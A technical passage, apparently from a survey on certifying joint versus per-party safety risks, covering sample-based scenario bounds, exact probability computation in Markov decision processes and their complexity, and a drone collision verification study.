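Suppose the policy is fixed, and the developer carries out n independent runs in which no party's constraint breaks. If the joint risk were above ε, each run would be clean with probability below 1 − ε, and all n would be clean with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The developer therefore needs enough runs to make this chance negligible:

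(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β, or n ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is roughly ln(1/β)/ε

This zero-failure test takes 688 clean runs to show a joint risk of at most 1% at 99.9% confidence. A policy with a joint risk above 1% would pass the test with probability at most 0.1%, which is different from a 0.1% probability that this particular policy is unsafe.

To have a good chance of passing, a policy must be much safer than the limit. A policy with a true joint risk of 0.5% would complete 688 runs without a failure only 3% of the time, and one with a risk of 0.1% would do so about half the time. The developer can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, which raises the number of runs to 920. But a developer who tests one version after another until one passes is more likely to get a pass by luck. To allow for ten versions, the developer divides β by ten, and each version then needs 917 runs without a failure.

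### Splitting the confidence and splitting the risk

Now suppose the developer certifies each of the 20 parties separately and wants to combine the certificates into a joint limit of 1%. Each test can be wrong, so the union bound applies first to the tests. If each test has a 0.005% chance of passing a party whose risk is above its limit, the chance that any of the 20 does so is at most 0.1%. The union bound also applies to the failures, so each party's risk limit is set at 0.05%, making the 20 limits add up to 1%.

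| What the test has to show | Risk limit | β for each test | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint risk | 1% | 0.1% | 688 |
| Each party's risk, confidence split 20 ways | 1% | 0.005% | 986 |
| Each party's risk, risk split 20 ways | 0.05% | 0.1% | 13,813 |
| Each party's risk, both split 20 ways | 0.05% | 0.005% | 19,803 |

Splitting the confidence adds 43% to the number of runs, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/β, but splitting the risk multiplies the number by 20, because n is inversely proportional to ε. With 1,000 parties, splitting the confidence would double the number of runs to 1,375, and also splitting the risk would raise it to about 1.4 million.

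The joint test needs far fewer runs because it checks a single event, that at least one party's constraint breaks. The separate certificates prove more than the developer needs. If all 20 parties checked the same 19,803 runs and found no violations, the joint test on those runs would show a joint risk below 0.035%, when the developer needs only 1%. The joint test's 688 runs are also enough for individual limits of 1%, since no party's risk can exceed the joint risk.

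This works only if every constraint is evaluated on the same runs. The parties can keep their constraints private by answering only yes or no for each numbered run. But if the hospital and the cold store each have only their own records, nobody can tell whether a given day met both parties' constraints. The difference in the number of days required also determines whether real operation can supply the evidence, since 688 days is less than two years and 19,803 days is about 54 years.

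### Choosing a policy from the samples

The scenario approach uses samples to choose the policy as well as to certify it. The developer draws N cases, finds the policy with the lowest loss among those that satisfy every constraint in all N cases, and then bounds the risk on cases outside the sample. This replaces a chance constraint with N ordinary constraints, which makes the problem easy to solve if each one is convex.

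The zero-failure test does not apply directly, because the decision was chosen to pass all N cases. But most of the cases do not affect the decision. A case is a support sample if removing it would change the decision, and a convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support samples. The developer could have solved the problem with only the support samples and got the same decision, leaving at least N − d cases as a fresh test of it.

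Nobody knows in advance which cases will be the support samples, so the developer has to allow for every possible choice. If C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d cases out of N, the union bound gives the condition

C(N, d) × (1 − ε)^(N−d) ≤ β

This splits the confidence C(N, d) ways, which is about 10¹¹⁸ with 4,500 cases and 50 decision variables. The bound on the risk is still about 6% at a β of 0.00001, because C(N, d) enters the bound only through its logarithm.

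Lam and Li (2019), in *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data*, give a sharper condition, which is exact for the hardest problems of this kind:

(sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i)) ≤ β

The left-hand side is the probability that a policy with risk ε fails at most d − 1 times in N runs. A developer choosing d decision variables therefore needs as many samples as a developer testing a finished policy and tolerating d − 1 failures. With one variable, the condition reduces to the zero-failure test. For instance, a developer can set one party's reserve to the highest demand in 688 sampled days and state, with 99.9% confidence, that demand will exceed it on at most 1% of days.

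If each of the 20 parties has its own reserve, there are 20 decision variables, and a joint limit of 1% requires about 3,660 sampled days. With 100 parties, it requires about 13,400. The number of samples grows here because each new party adds a decision variable; the added constraint alone would not increase it.

When the parties want only individual limits, a developer could still enforce all the constraints jointly at the strictest party's limit. Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, point out that this is much stricter than necessary when there are many constraints or the limits differ widely. They instead sample each constraint separately, with a sample size that depends on its support rank, the number of dimensions of the decision that the constraint can restrict.

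Suppose the hospital's limit is 0.01% and the other 19 parties accept 2%. Enforcing everything jointly at 0.01% would take about 367,000 sampled days for every party. If each party has its own sample and the confidence is split 20 ways, the hospital's reserve needs about 99,000 days and each of the others needs 491. Smaller samples also lower the cost of the plan, because each party has fewer extreme days to cover.

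### Shared and private samples compared

Parties may also have to use separate samples because they will not share their data. Margellos, Falsone and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed constrained optimization and consensus in uncertain networks via proximal minimization*, study agents that must agree on one decision while keeping their costs, constraints and samples private. Each agent starts with a decision that satisfies its own constraints. In every round, it averages its proposal with those it receives from its neighbours, then proposes the decision that minimises its own cost plus a penalty for moving away from that average. The penalty grows from round to round. If all costs and constraints are convex, the proposals converge to a decision that is optimal for the group.

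That decision satisfies every agent's constraint on that agent's own samples. Its probability of satisfying all the constraints in a new case depends on which agents held which samples. Margellos and colleagues compare three bounds on the joint risk.

If all the agents hold the same samples, "every constraint holds" is a single condition, so the scenario bound applies once and the number of agents does not appear in it.

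If each agent has its own independent samples, the simplest method is to split the confidence among the agents, apply the scenario bound to each, and add up the resulting bounds. The sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents and is needlessly pessimistic. With 50 decision variables there are at most 50 support samples altogether, but the sum allows for 50 from each agent, or 1,000 for 20 agents.

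Their tighter bound uses this limit. It gives each agent a risk that depends on how many support samples that agent contributes, then takes the largest total risk over all ways of distributing 50 support samples among the agents. In their main case, which has 20 agents, an even distribution is the worst. Ten agents contribute three support samples each, with a risk of 0.93% per agent, and ten contribute two each, with a risk of 0.77% per agent, for a total of 16.9%. If one agent contributed all 50, the total would be 14.1%.

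With 50 decision variables, 4,500 samples per agent and a β of 0.00001, the three formulas give these limits on the joint risk:

| Agents | Shared samples | Private samples, simple sum | Private samples, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | 62% | 12.2% |
| 20 | 6.2% | 125% (vacuous) | 16.9% |
| 100 | 6.2% | 627% (vacuous) | 53.8% |

The simple sum becomes vacuous at 17 agents. The tighter bound also grows with the number of agents and becomes vacuous at about 200. Once there are more agents than decision variables, each new agent adds nearly half a percentage point to this bound, even if it contributes no support samples. With 20 agents, the 90,000 private samples give a weaker guarantee than 4,500 shared samples.

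Margellos and colleagues also checked the bounds in a simulation with six agents. Each agent had 4,500 measurements of its own signal, and together they looked for one combination of 50 cosine waves that stayed as close as possible to all six signals. The largest gap between the agreed curve and any measurement was 0.88. The probability that a new case would exceed this gap for at least one agent was at most 37% by the simple sum and 9.7% by the tighter bound. The measured rate on 80,000 new cases was about 1%.

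### Bounding all the risks together

Ten years later, Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026) showed in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* that much of the penalty for private samples came from the earlier proof. They bound the parties' risks collectively instead of one at a time.

In the simplest case, the policy is already finished and each of the 20 parties checks it on n private runs of its own. The probability that all the runs are clean is (1 − p_1)ⁿ × … × (1 − p_20)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nS), where S is the sum of the 20 individual risks. If S were above 1%, the probability of 691 clean runs for every party would be below 0.1%. So 691 clean runs each show, with 99.9% confidence, that S is at most 1%, and by the union bound the joint risk is then at most 1% too. The separate certificates needed 19,803 runs each because they allowed for all 20 parties having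 risks near the limit of what their tests could detect and all 20 being lucky, which is extremely unlikely when the samples are independent.

S is also the average number of parties harmed in a run, so this test limits that average as well as the joint risk, and it is harder to pass when failures overlap. Suppose the only danger is a total blackout on 0.1% of days. The policy passes a shared test of 688 runs about half the time. The private tests use 13,820 runs in total, each with its own 0.1% chance of a blackout, so the policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. If the same 0.1% joint risk came from mutually exclusive failures, the policy would also pass the private tests about half the time.

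Garatti and colleagues extend the argument to policies that the developer chooses from the samples. In their example, each party has 1,000 samples, the total number of support samples is at most 100, and β is 0.00001. The risk limit for one party alone is 15.8%. The sum of the separate limits passes 100% at 50 parties, while the collective limit levels off at about 17.2%. They prove that the collective limit stays below a fixed ceiling however many parties there are. In another example, with 100 parties, 3,000 samples each and one support sample per party, the separate limits add up to 91% and the collective limit is 5.4%.

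For 20 agents with 4,500 private samples and 50 decision variables, the collective formula gives a joint limit of about 2.1%, compared with 16.9% in 2016. Part of the improvement comes from better formulas for a single constraint. Margellos and colleagues used a simple explicit formula to make the three methods easy to compare. The sharper condition lowers the limit for shared samples from 6.2% to 1.9% and the simple sum from 125% to 41%. In this fairer comparison, keeping the samples private raises the joint limit only from 1.9% to 2.1%.

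The collective limit gives each individual party a weaker guarantee. The version that gives these low joint limits sets a minimum for the product of the parties' chances of being safe, so one party could have nearly all the risk. In the 20-agent case, each agent's individual limit is therefore about 2.1%, while the 2016 method gives 0.77% to an agent with two support samples. A developer who wants to publish both kinds of limit can calculate them from the same samples and divide β between them, which loosens each limit only slightly.

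The ceiling also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the total number of support samples does not grow with the number of parties. This holds if all parties share one decision of fixed size, such as a single set of policy parameters, but not if every party adds a reserve of its own. The second is non-degeneracy, which means that the support samples alone are almost certain to reproduce the decision. Garatti and colleagues expect to remove this assumption, as earlier work did for a single constraint.

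*On the probabilistic feasibility of solutions in multi-agent optimization problems under uncertainty* (Pantazis, Fele and Margellos, 2020) considers agents whose only uncertainty is a cost that depends on their combined decisions, as when many electric cars charge at once and affect the price of electricity. The paper's bound depends on the size of one agent's decision, not on the number of agents. But the bound covers the uncertain cost, and each agent's own constraints are fixed, so the hospital could not use it to find how likely it is to lose power.

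The other result deals with parties that pursue their own interests. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own decision while the others keep theirs. A game may have many equilibria, and the developer may not know which one the parties will reach. *A posteriori probabilistic feasibility guarantees for Nash equilibria in uncertain multi-agent games* (Pantazis, Fele and Margellos, 2020) therefore bounds the risk for every decision that satisfies the sampled constraints, which includes all the equilibria. The bound depends on how many samples form the boundary of this set, which the developer can count only after drawing the samples. With 4,500 shared samples and a β of 0.00001 divided equally among the possible counts, the bound is about 3.2% if 20 samples form the boundary and 17.6% if 200 do. Covering every equilibrium can therefore give a weak guarantee when each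 party's constraints add to the boundary.

### When the samples do not represent deployment

All these bounds assume that the samples are independent draws from the distribution the policy will face in use. Conformal methods, which also derive guarantees from data, need a similar assumption. The confidence level accounts for unlucky draws, but not for sampling from the wrong distribution.

For instance, 688 consecutive days of clean operation are not 688 independent tests of a power network. They include at most two winters, so if the main danger is a severe winter, they provide only one or two relevant cases. Simulated runs can be independent, but they all share the simulator's errors, and adding more clean runs doesn't reduce those errors.

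The policy can also change the distribution. If the pumping station's operators sell its generator because they expect the new controller to keep the supply reliable, records from before the sale understate the risk. A new policy therefore needs samples that reflect how the parties will respond to it.

Another weakness of private samples is that nobody else can check them. A party that invents a few extreme days makes the shared policy protect it more than the others, who end up worse off. If a party instead leaves out its bad days, it gets too little protection and makes the joint limit wrong for everyone who relies on it.

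Lam and Li address a more tractable problem, in which the developer has too few records for the scenario approach but knows the general form of the distribution, for example that demand is normal with an unknown average and variance. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the records to define a set of distributions that contains the true one with high confidence.
2. Choose one distribution to simulate from, and find the highest risk that any distribution in the set could give to an event whose simulated risk is δ.
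3. Make δ small enough that this worst case is at most ε, and run as many simulated cases as the scenario approach requires for δ.

The records then only have to narrow down the unknown parameters, and a computer simulates the large sample. The guarantee can fail if the set misses the true distribution or if the simulated sample is unrepresentative, so the two error probabilities add. The guarantee also depends on the assumed form of the distribution being right, which is hard to confirm for rare events with few records.

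Lam and Li show that simulating from a mixture that spreads its samples more widely can require fewer runs than simulating from the best estimate of the true distribution. Suppose failures on the grid happen only on cold evenings, and the simulator produces cold evenings five times as often as they really occur. If 688 clean runs show that the simulated joint risk is at most 1%, the real joint risk is at most 0.2%. If the simulator instead produces cold evenings only a fifth as often as they occur, the real joint risk could be as high as 5% after the same 688 clean runs.

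## The cost of computing a joint probability exactly

A developer who has a finite model with every transition probability specified can calculate the joint risk under that model instead of estimating it from samples, so the result needs no confidence level. The calculation time depends on what the parties' constraints require. Computing one joint probability can take less work than computing 20 individual ones, or tens of thousands of times more.

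### A probability as the solution of linear equations

In a Markov decision process, a controller picks an action in each state, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action and leaves a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines these probabilities.

Suppose a mains fault has left the hospital on two backup generators. In each half-hour, the chances are:

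| Generators working now | Mains returns | Two working next | One working next | None working next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| One | 40% | 10% | 38% | 12% |

Let x_2 be the probability that the hospital loses all power before the mains returns, starting with two working generators, and let x_1 be the same probability starting with one. Each is the average of the probabilities at the next step, weighted by the chance of each move:

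x_2 = 0.5 x_2 + 0.1 x_1

x_1 = 0.12 + 0.1 x_2 + 0.38 x_1

The solution is x_1 = 20% and x_2 = 4%. A model with 10,000 states gives up to 10,000 such equations, which standard software solves the same way. The developer first has to set the probability to zero in every state from which failure is impossible. Otherwise a state that loops to itself forever gives the equation x = x, which any number satisfies.

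For a fixed period, the computer can work backwards without solving equations. It gives every failed state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeatedly replaces the value of each state that has not failed with the weighted average of its successors' values. After k rounds, each state's value is the probability of failure within k steps. For the hospital with two generators, this probability is 0% after one half-hour and 1.2% after two. If each of 10,000 states has ten possible successors, a day of 48 half-hours takes 4.8 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

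The calculation also works forwards, from the expected number of visits to each state. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) uses this version in its proofs. Starting from two working generators, the hospital spends an average of 2.07 half-hours with two and 0.33 with one. Each half-hour with one has a 12% chance of ending in failure, so the probability of failure is 0.33 × 12%, again about 4%.

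### When the joint probability takes less work

Many safety constraints have the form "never enter this set of states". The hospital's set might contain every state in which its supply is below its minimum, and the pumping station has its own set. At least one constraint is broken exactly when the run enters the union of the 20 sets, so the joint probability takes one calculation, with the union as the set of failed states.

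Computing the individual probabilities takes 20 calculations, one for each set. The joint calculation is smaller than each of these because it has no unknowns for states inside any party's set. If each set contains 200 of the 10,000 states and no two overlap, the joint problem has at most 6,000 unknowns, while each individual problem has up to 9,800.

If operations stop at the first violation, one forward calculation is enough for the joint risk and all 20 individual risks. It gives the probability that the run ends in each failed state, and each risk is the sum of the probabilities for the relevant failed states. If operations continue after a violation, a run that has already harmed the hospital can go on to harm the pumping station, so each party needs its own calculation.

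It is still easy to find a policy that satisfies constraints of this kind with certainty. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019) note in *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* that avoiding several sets with probability 1 reduces to avoiding their union, which takes time proportional to the size of the model. It is much harder to ensure that every run avoids at least one of the sets, where the set may differ from run to run. For example, a controller might have to protect at least one of two hospitals every day, but not always the same one. That problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

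### What the model has to remember

A cold store can go without power for an hour but not for six, so its safety constraint depends on the past. To check the constraint, the developer adds a monitor, a small automaton that runs alongside the model and records the relevant history. Here the monitor counts consecutive half-hours without power, and the cold store violates the constraint when the count reaches 12. The original model has 10,000 states and the count has 12 safe values, 0 to 11, so the combined model has 10,000 × 12 = 120,000 states in which the cold store is still safe.

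Computing the individual risks of 20 parties with such constraints takes 20 calculations of this size. Computing the joint risk requires tracking all 20 counts at once, because any of them could reach 12 next. That gives up to 10,000 × 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁵, states. The number may be much smaller, because the model needs only the combinations of counts that can occur. If every shortage hits all 20 parties together, their counts are always equal and 12 combinations are enough.

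The same growth affects the constraint "my request is served by the end of the day", even though its monitor has only two states, served and not yet served. Computing one party's own risk involves 20,000 states. The probability that every request is served depends on which ones are still outstanding, and for 20 requests there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. The joint problem therefore has about 10.5 billion states, and storing one number for each takes 84 gigabytes. Thirty parties would need about 86 terabytes.

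"Never enter" constraints avoid this growth because a single violation means they are not all satisfied, so the computation doesn't need to track anything after it. Serving the hospital's request doesn't determine whether the other 19 will be served, so the computation must still keep track of them.

The joint problem can be smaller when the requests or the parties' targets have a special structure. If the controller always serves the requests in the same order, the monitor has to track only how many have been served, which gives 21 × 10,000 = 210,000 states. If the parties' targets are nested, the joint problem is no larger than an individual one. For example, if each party wants the reservoir to reach a certain level at least once during the day, all the parties are satisfied exactly when it reaches the highest of these levels.

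### Adding and subtracting the overlaps

Inclusion–exclusion gives the chance of any failure exactly, from the probabilities of all the overlaps:

P(V_1 ∪ … ∪ V_m) = (sum over single parties) − (sum over pairs) + (sum over triples) − …

Suppose three parties each fail with probability 1%, each pair fails together with probability 0.5%, and all three fail together with probability 0.2%. The probability that at least one fails is then 3% − 1.5% + 0.2% = 1.7%.

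For unserved requests, each inclusion–exclusion term is a small problem. Parties 3 and 7 both go unserved exactly when the run avoids every state that serves either of them, so the probability of this overlap is the probability of never entering those states, which can be computed on the original 10,000 states. For 20 parties, inclusion–exclusion replaces one problem of 10.5 billion states with about a million problems of 10,000 states, which need little memory and can run in parallel. At 4.8 million multiplications per problem and a billion multiplications per second, the computation takes about 84 minutes for 20 parties and 167 years for 40.

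Rounding errors can also make the result useless. If each term has an error of up to one in a million, the errors in a million terms can add up to about 1, which is the full range of a probability.

The developer can stop the calculation after the pairs. The sum over single parties is the union bound, and subtracting the sum over pairs gives a lower limit on the chance of any failure. For 20 parties this takes 210 small problems (20 single parties and 190 pairs), or about one second. The 190 overlaps between pairs also give Hunter's upper bound, which subtracts the overlaps along a tree from the union bound. When the parties' requests must all be served, this is probably the best practical use of exact calculation, because it quickly gives proved upper and lower limits.

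### Why no shortcut works for every model

In general, the computation needed to find a joint probability exactly probably has to grow exponentially with the number of parties. Suppose chance alone decides 30 events in turn, each with two equally likely outcomes, such as whether a repair crew first reaches the street on its left or its right. A chain of about 90 states can describe this. Each party is served if any one of three particular outcomes occurs. For example, party 1 might be served if event 1 goes left, event 5 goes right or event 9 goes left.

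A party goes unserved only if all three of its outcomes go against it, so its individual risk is 1/8. The chance that everyone is served is the number of combinations of outcomes that suit every party, divided by 2³⁰. Counting these combinations means counting the solutions of a logical formula with one clause for each party. This problem is #P-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve every other problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. Computing a joint probability exactly is therefore #P-hard, even when the model is tiny and the individual probabilities are obvious.

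Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar chain in which the controller decides some of the events and chance decides the others. They prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a policy can serve every party with certainty. The result holds for both joint and individual guarantees because, if each of the 20 parties is served with probability 1, every failure probability is zero, and by the union bound all the parties are served together with probability 1.

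These worst-case results imply that no method is fast for every model, assuming the standard conjectures about computation. A particular grid may still have the fixed order or nested targets that make the problem small.

### Estimating the risk of any failure

Although the exact joint risk is hard to compute, Richard Karp and Michael Luby showed in the 1980s how to estimate the probability of a union efficiently. Their method needs three inputs:

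- the exact probability p_i of each party's violation;
- a way to draw random runs in which party i's constraint breaks;
- a way to tell which other parties' constraints break in the same run.

Let p_i be the probability that party i's constraint breaks, and let S be the sum of these probabilities. For each sample, the computer picks party i with probability p_i/S, draws a run in which that party's constraint breaks, and records 1/N, where N is the number of parties whose constraints break in that run. The average of the recorded numbers, multiplied by S, estimates the joint risk.

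The factor 1/N, where N is the number of parties a run harms, corrects for double counting. A run that harms five parties can be drawn through any of the five, so it appears five times too often, and each appearance counts as one fifth. If each of 20 parties has a 1% risk and all are always harmed together, every sample counts as 1/20, and the estimate is the summed risk of 20% times 1/20, or 1%. If no two are ever harmed together, every sample counts as 1 and the estimate is 20%.

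For a Markov chain, the first two inputs come from the same equations, which give p_i and the probabilities needed to draw the runs. The computer multiplies the probability of each move by the chance of eventual failure from the next state, then divides by the chance of eventual failure from the current state. For the hospital with two working generators, the chance of losing one rises from 10% to 10% × 20%/4% = 50%, the chance of keeping both stays at 50%, and the chance that the mains returns falls to zero. With one working generator, the chance of total failure in the next half-hour rises from 12% to 60%. Every run drawn with these probabilities ends in a power loss, and the runs occur in the same proportions as power-loss runs under the original probabilities. For a fixed period, the adjusted probabilities also depend on how much time is left.

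The number of samples needed depends on the number of parties and doesn't increase as failures become rarer. For 20 parties, 7,600 samples are always enough for a standard error of 5% of the true risk. If the joint risk were one in a million, ordinary simulation would need about 400 million runs to reach the same accuracy, because almost none of the runs would contain a failure.

This does not contradict the hardness result, which concerns exact values. Karp and Luby's method estimates the risk of any failure well, and that is the number that matters for a safety guarantee. The method does not accurately estimate the chance that every party is served when that chance is tiny. Even deciding whether that chance is above zero can be NP-complete, since Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues list the problem of finding a path that visits several sets as NP-complete even in an ordinary graph. Because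 the method gives only an estimate with a confidence level, a regulator who requires a proof would have to use the bounds from single parties and pairs.

### Finding a policy with separate thresholds

So far the policy has been fixed. Etessami, Kwiatkowska, Vardi and Yannakakis study the harder task of finding one. Given a Markov decision process, a list of properties and a minimum probability r_i for each property i, they ask whether a single policy can satisfy each property i with probability at least r_i. These are individual guarantees with ε_i = 1 − r_i. In one of their examples, a server should respond to every request from each of two clients, and raising the probability of this for one client may lower it for the other.

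Sometimes a policy must choose randomly between actions to meet every client's requirement. Suppose there are three actions. The first reaches client 1's goal with probability 60% and never reaches client 2's. The second reaches client 2's goal with probability 80% and never reaches client 1's. The third reaches each goal with probability 50%. If client 1 requires 55% and client 2 requires 20%, no single action meets both requirements. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the first and third actions does, because it reaches client 1's goal with probability 55% and client 2's with probability 25%.

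Randour and colleagues prove that policies with several thresholds can need randomness, using an example in which only a fair coin flip meets every threshold. The same happens on the grid if one spare generator can go to either the hospital or the pumping station, and each must receive it with probability at least 50%. Both can never receive it, so a joint guarantee is impossible at any positive probability.

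The algorithm of Etessami and colleagues has five steps:

1. Add a monitor for every property to the model.
2. For each group of properties, find the states from which the controller can satisfy the whole group with certainty.
3. Add a final state for each group, which the controller may enter from any of those states.
4. Solve a linear program whose unknowns are the expected number of times y(s, a) that the controller takes action a in state s.
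5. In each state, choose each action with a probability proportional to its y(s, a).

The linear program has two kinds of constraints. For every non-final state, the expected number of departures must equal the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals. For every party i, the total probability of arriving in a final state that satisfies that party's property must be at least r_i. A solution gives a policy directly, and if there is no solution, no policy meets the thresholds.

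The running time is polynomial in the size of the model but, in general, exponential in the number of properties, because the monitors' state counts multiply and there is a final state for each group. If the run ends as soon as it reaches any target, the running time is also polynomial in the number of parties, because the developer can skip the first three steps and each party adds only one inequality.

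The memory a controller needs can also grow exponentially. Randour and colleagues describe a process that makes k random choices between left and right. The controller must then make k choices, each the opposite of the corresponding random one. On the grid, 20 parties might form ten pairs. Chance would decide which member of each pair gets power in the morning, and the controller would have to serve the other in the afternoon. To satisfy all 20 with certainty, the controller has to remember ten outcomes, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states.

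Parties still negotiating their limits may want to see every achievable combination of probabilities. Etessami and colleagues show that the boundary of this set is a surface made of flat pieces. Even for two goals, the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the model. But the developer can efficiently compute an approximate boundary to any chosen accuracy. For two parties, this boundary is a curve that shows how much protection one party would have to give up for the other to gain a percentage point.

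A different problem arises when one party demands certainty and the rest accept a probabilistic guarantee. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) studies policies that satisfy one property on every possible run and another with at least a given probability. These properties describe what happens infinitely often in an endless run. The problem belongs to a class that probably contains no NP-complete problems, but no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known, and the best policy may need unlimited memory. Over a single day in a finite model, every possible run has a positive probability, so certainty is the same as probability 1.

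### Long-run averages reverse the order

*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) studies policies that must keep several long-run averages above given levels, such as the average power each party receives over an endless run. Its joint guarantee requires all the averages to reach their levels in the same run with at least a stated probability. Its separate guarantee, which the paper calls conjunctive, sets a minimum probability for each average to reach its level.

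The joint version can be solved in time polynomial in both the size of the model and the number of averages. The method for the separate version takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of averages, because the linear program has to track more kinds of run. For a joint limit, there are only two kinds, since a run either meets all the levels or counts as a failure. With separate limits, a run that satisfies only parties 3 and 7 still counts towards their limits, so the program needs a set of unknowns for each group of parties. With 20 parties, that makes 1,048,576 sets instead of two.

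The running example shows why the groups matter. It requires each of two averages to reach 0.5 with probability at least 80%, so at least 60% of runs must satisfy both. It also sets minimum expected values for the averages. The policy that meets all the requirements reaches both levels in 60% of runs, only the first in 20%, and only the second in 20%. Any policy that works needs all three kinds of run.

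Adding a joint limit to the separate limits for each party, such as a 1% joint limit on top of 0.2% separate limits, takes little extra computation. In the linear program for long-run averages, it only doubles the number of unknowns.

The exponential running time comes from this particular method, and a small change in the constraint can remove it. The separate limits above require each average to settle at or above its level. Randour and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, in which each average only has to keep returning to its level. The controller can then favour one party until its average is high enough, favour the next party for much longer, and so on, with ever longer turns. They solve the separate version of this weaker condition in polynomial time, even with many parties. The weaker condition would be little use to the hospital, which could go without power for years before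 its average returned to its level.

### Why joint guarantees are not always more expensive

The belief that a joint guarantee is harder to compute comes partly from chance-constrained optimisation, where it usually is. In a finite model, much of that difficulty has already gone into building the model, because each state describes all the parties at once. What remains depends on how much the calculation has to remember about each run:

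| Task | Constraint for each party | Joint limit | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a fixed policy | Never enter a set of states | One calculation on the union | One calculation per party |
| Check a fixed policy | Request served by the end of the period | #P-hard in the number of parties | One small calculation per party |
| Find a policy | Never enter a set of states | One yes/no record of any violation | Published method exponential in the number of parties |
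| Find a policy | Request served at some point | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Find a policy | Long-run average settles above a level | Polynomial in the number of parties | Published method exponential in the number of parties |

Separate limits are easy to check for a fixed policy because the developer can calculate one party's risk while ignoring the other 19. Finding a policy that meets the limits is harder because the planner must keep a record for every party.

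For separate "never enter" limits, the exponential method comes from work by Randour and colleagues on the lowest value a quantity takes during a run. They also found that if all the limits concern the same quantity, such as the voltage on one line that several parties connect to, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many limits there are.

The counts in the table start from an existing model, which favours joint limits because they can require a much larger model. Suppose that 100 shared states describe weather and demand, and that each of 20 parties has equipment that is either sound or worn. The developer can check the hospital's individual limit on a 200-state model that leaves out the other parties' equipment, and 20 such models are easy to build. A joint model that includes every party's equipment has 100 × 2²⁰, or about 105 million, states. Checking the joint limit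 still takes only one calculation, but the model has about 26,000 times as many states as the 20 small models combined.

Limits on running totals can be hard to handle even for one party. Suppose the hospital must get through an outage on at most 500 litres of diesel with probability at least 95%. The model then has to track the fuel used so far, which multiplies the number of states by about 500. Randour and colleagues cite a proof that finding a policy for even one such limit is PSPACE-hard, because the budget can be a very large number written in only a few digits. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014), an overview of these results, notes that allowing many limits therefore adds almost nothing to the worst-case difficulty.

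Some totals can go down as well as up, like the charge in a battery. Randour and colleagues prove that with several such totals and no fixed end to the run, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a policy meets all the limits. A fixed period avoids this because it makes the number of possible histories finite.

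## Experiments on drones, software agents and language models

A full joint calculation is usually too large for a learned system, so developers calculate probabilities for smaller parts of the problem and combine them. Five studies from 2026 did this for drones, software agents and language models. Each system has to meet several constraints at once, though none serves 20 outside parties. Most of the studies give enough numbers to compare the combined bound with the true risk.

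### Collisions between drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied teams of three, five or seven simulated drones on a 20 × 20 grid. A team has 200 steps to reach three targets, and drones within eight cells of each other exchange short messages. A neural network controls each drone. Such networks are too complex to verify directly, so Farooq and Iqbal verified simpler copies of them in four steps:

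1. Record 100,000 of the networks' decisions and fit a decision tree to them for each drone. On decisions held back from the fitting, the trees of the five-drone team chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.
2. Turn the trees into a Markov chain. The drones start at random positions, and each tree sometimes takes a random action instead of its predicted one, to allow for its imperfect fit.
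3. For each pair of drones, calculate the probability that the two ever enter the same cell.
4. Add up the probabilities for all the pairs.

If each drone had a different owner, each owner would be a party with the constraint "my drone never collides". Adding over pairs of drones gives a tighter bound than adding over owners, because a collision between two drones harms two owners. With seven drones, the sum over owners would be twice the sum over pairs.

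| Drones | Pairs | Sum of the pair risks | Chance of any collision | Source of the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10% | Direct calculation on the joint model |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.2% | Simulation of the neural networks |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38% | Simulation |

The sums are close to the true figures because two collisions in the same run are rare. Even with 50,000 simulated runs, the standard error on a risk of 0.38% would be about 0.03 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the gap for seven drones.

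A team of ten drones has 45 pairs. At 0.03% per pair, the sum is 1.35%, above the 1% collision limit set by Farooq and Iqbal. They attribute this to conservatism that builds up as the team grows, and suggest tighter bounds or checking nearby drones in groups. But if collisions were independent, the true risk would be 1.34%, still above the limit. A tighter bound would help only if collisions cluster more in larger teams, which Farooq and Iqbal think may happen when drones are more crowded.

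These figures are not a full proof. When the verifier checks one pair, it represents the other drones by a random process that Farooq and Iqbal fitted to 1,000 recorded runs. The process distinguishes 48 situations, four of which never occurred in the recordings. Halving the data changed the collision figure by 0.08 percentage points. Farooq and Iqbal take this as the largest error for any one pair and multiply it by 21, because each pair has its own approximate model, to get 1.68 points. Adding this to 0.41% gives 2.09%, about twice the limit, although they state that the total for seven drones would still be well below 1%.

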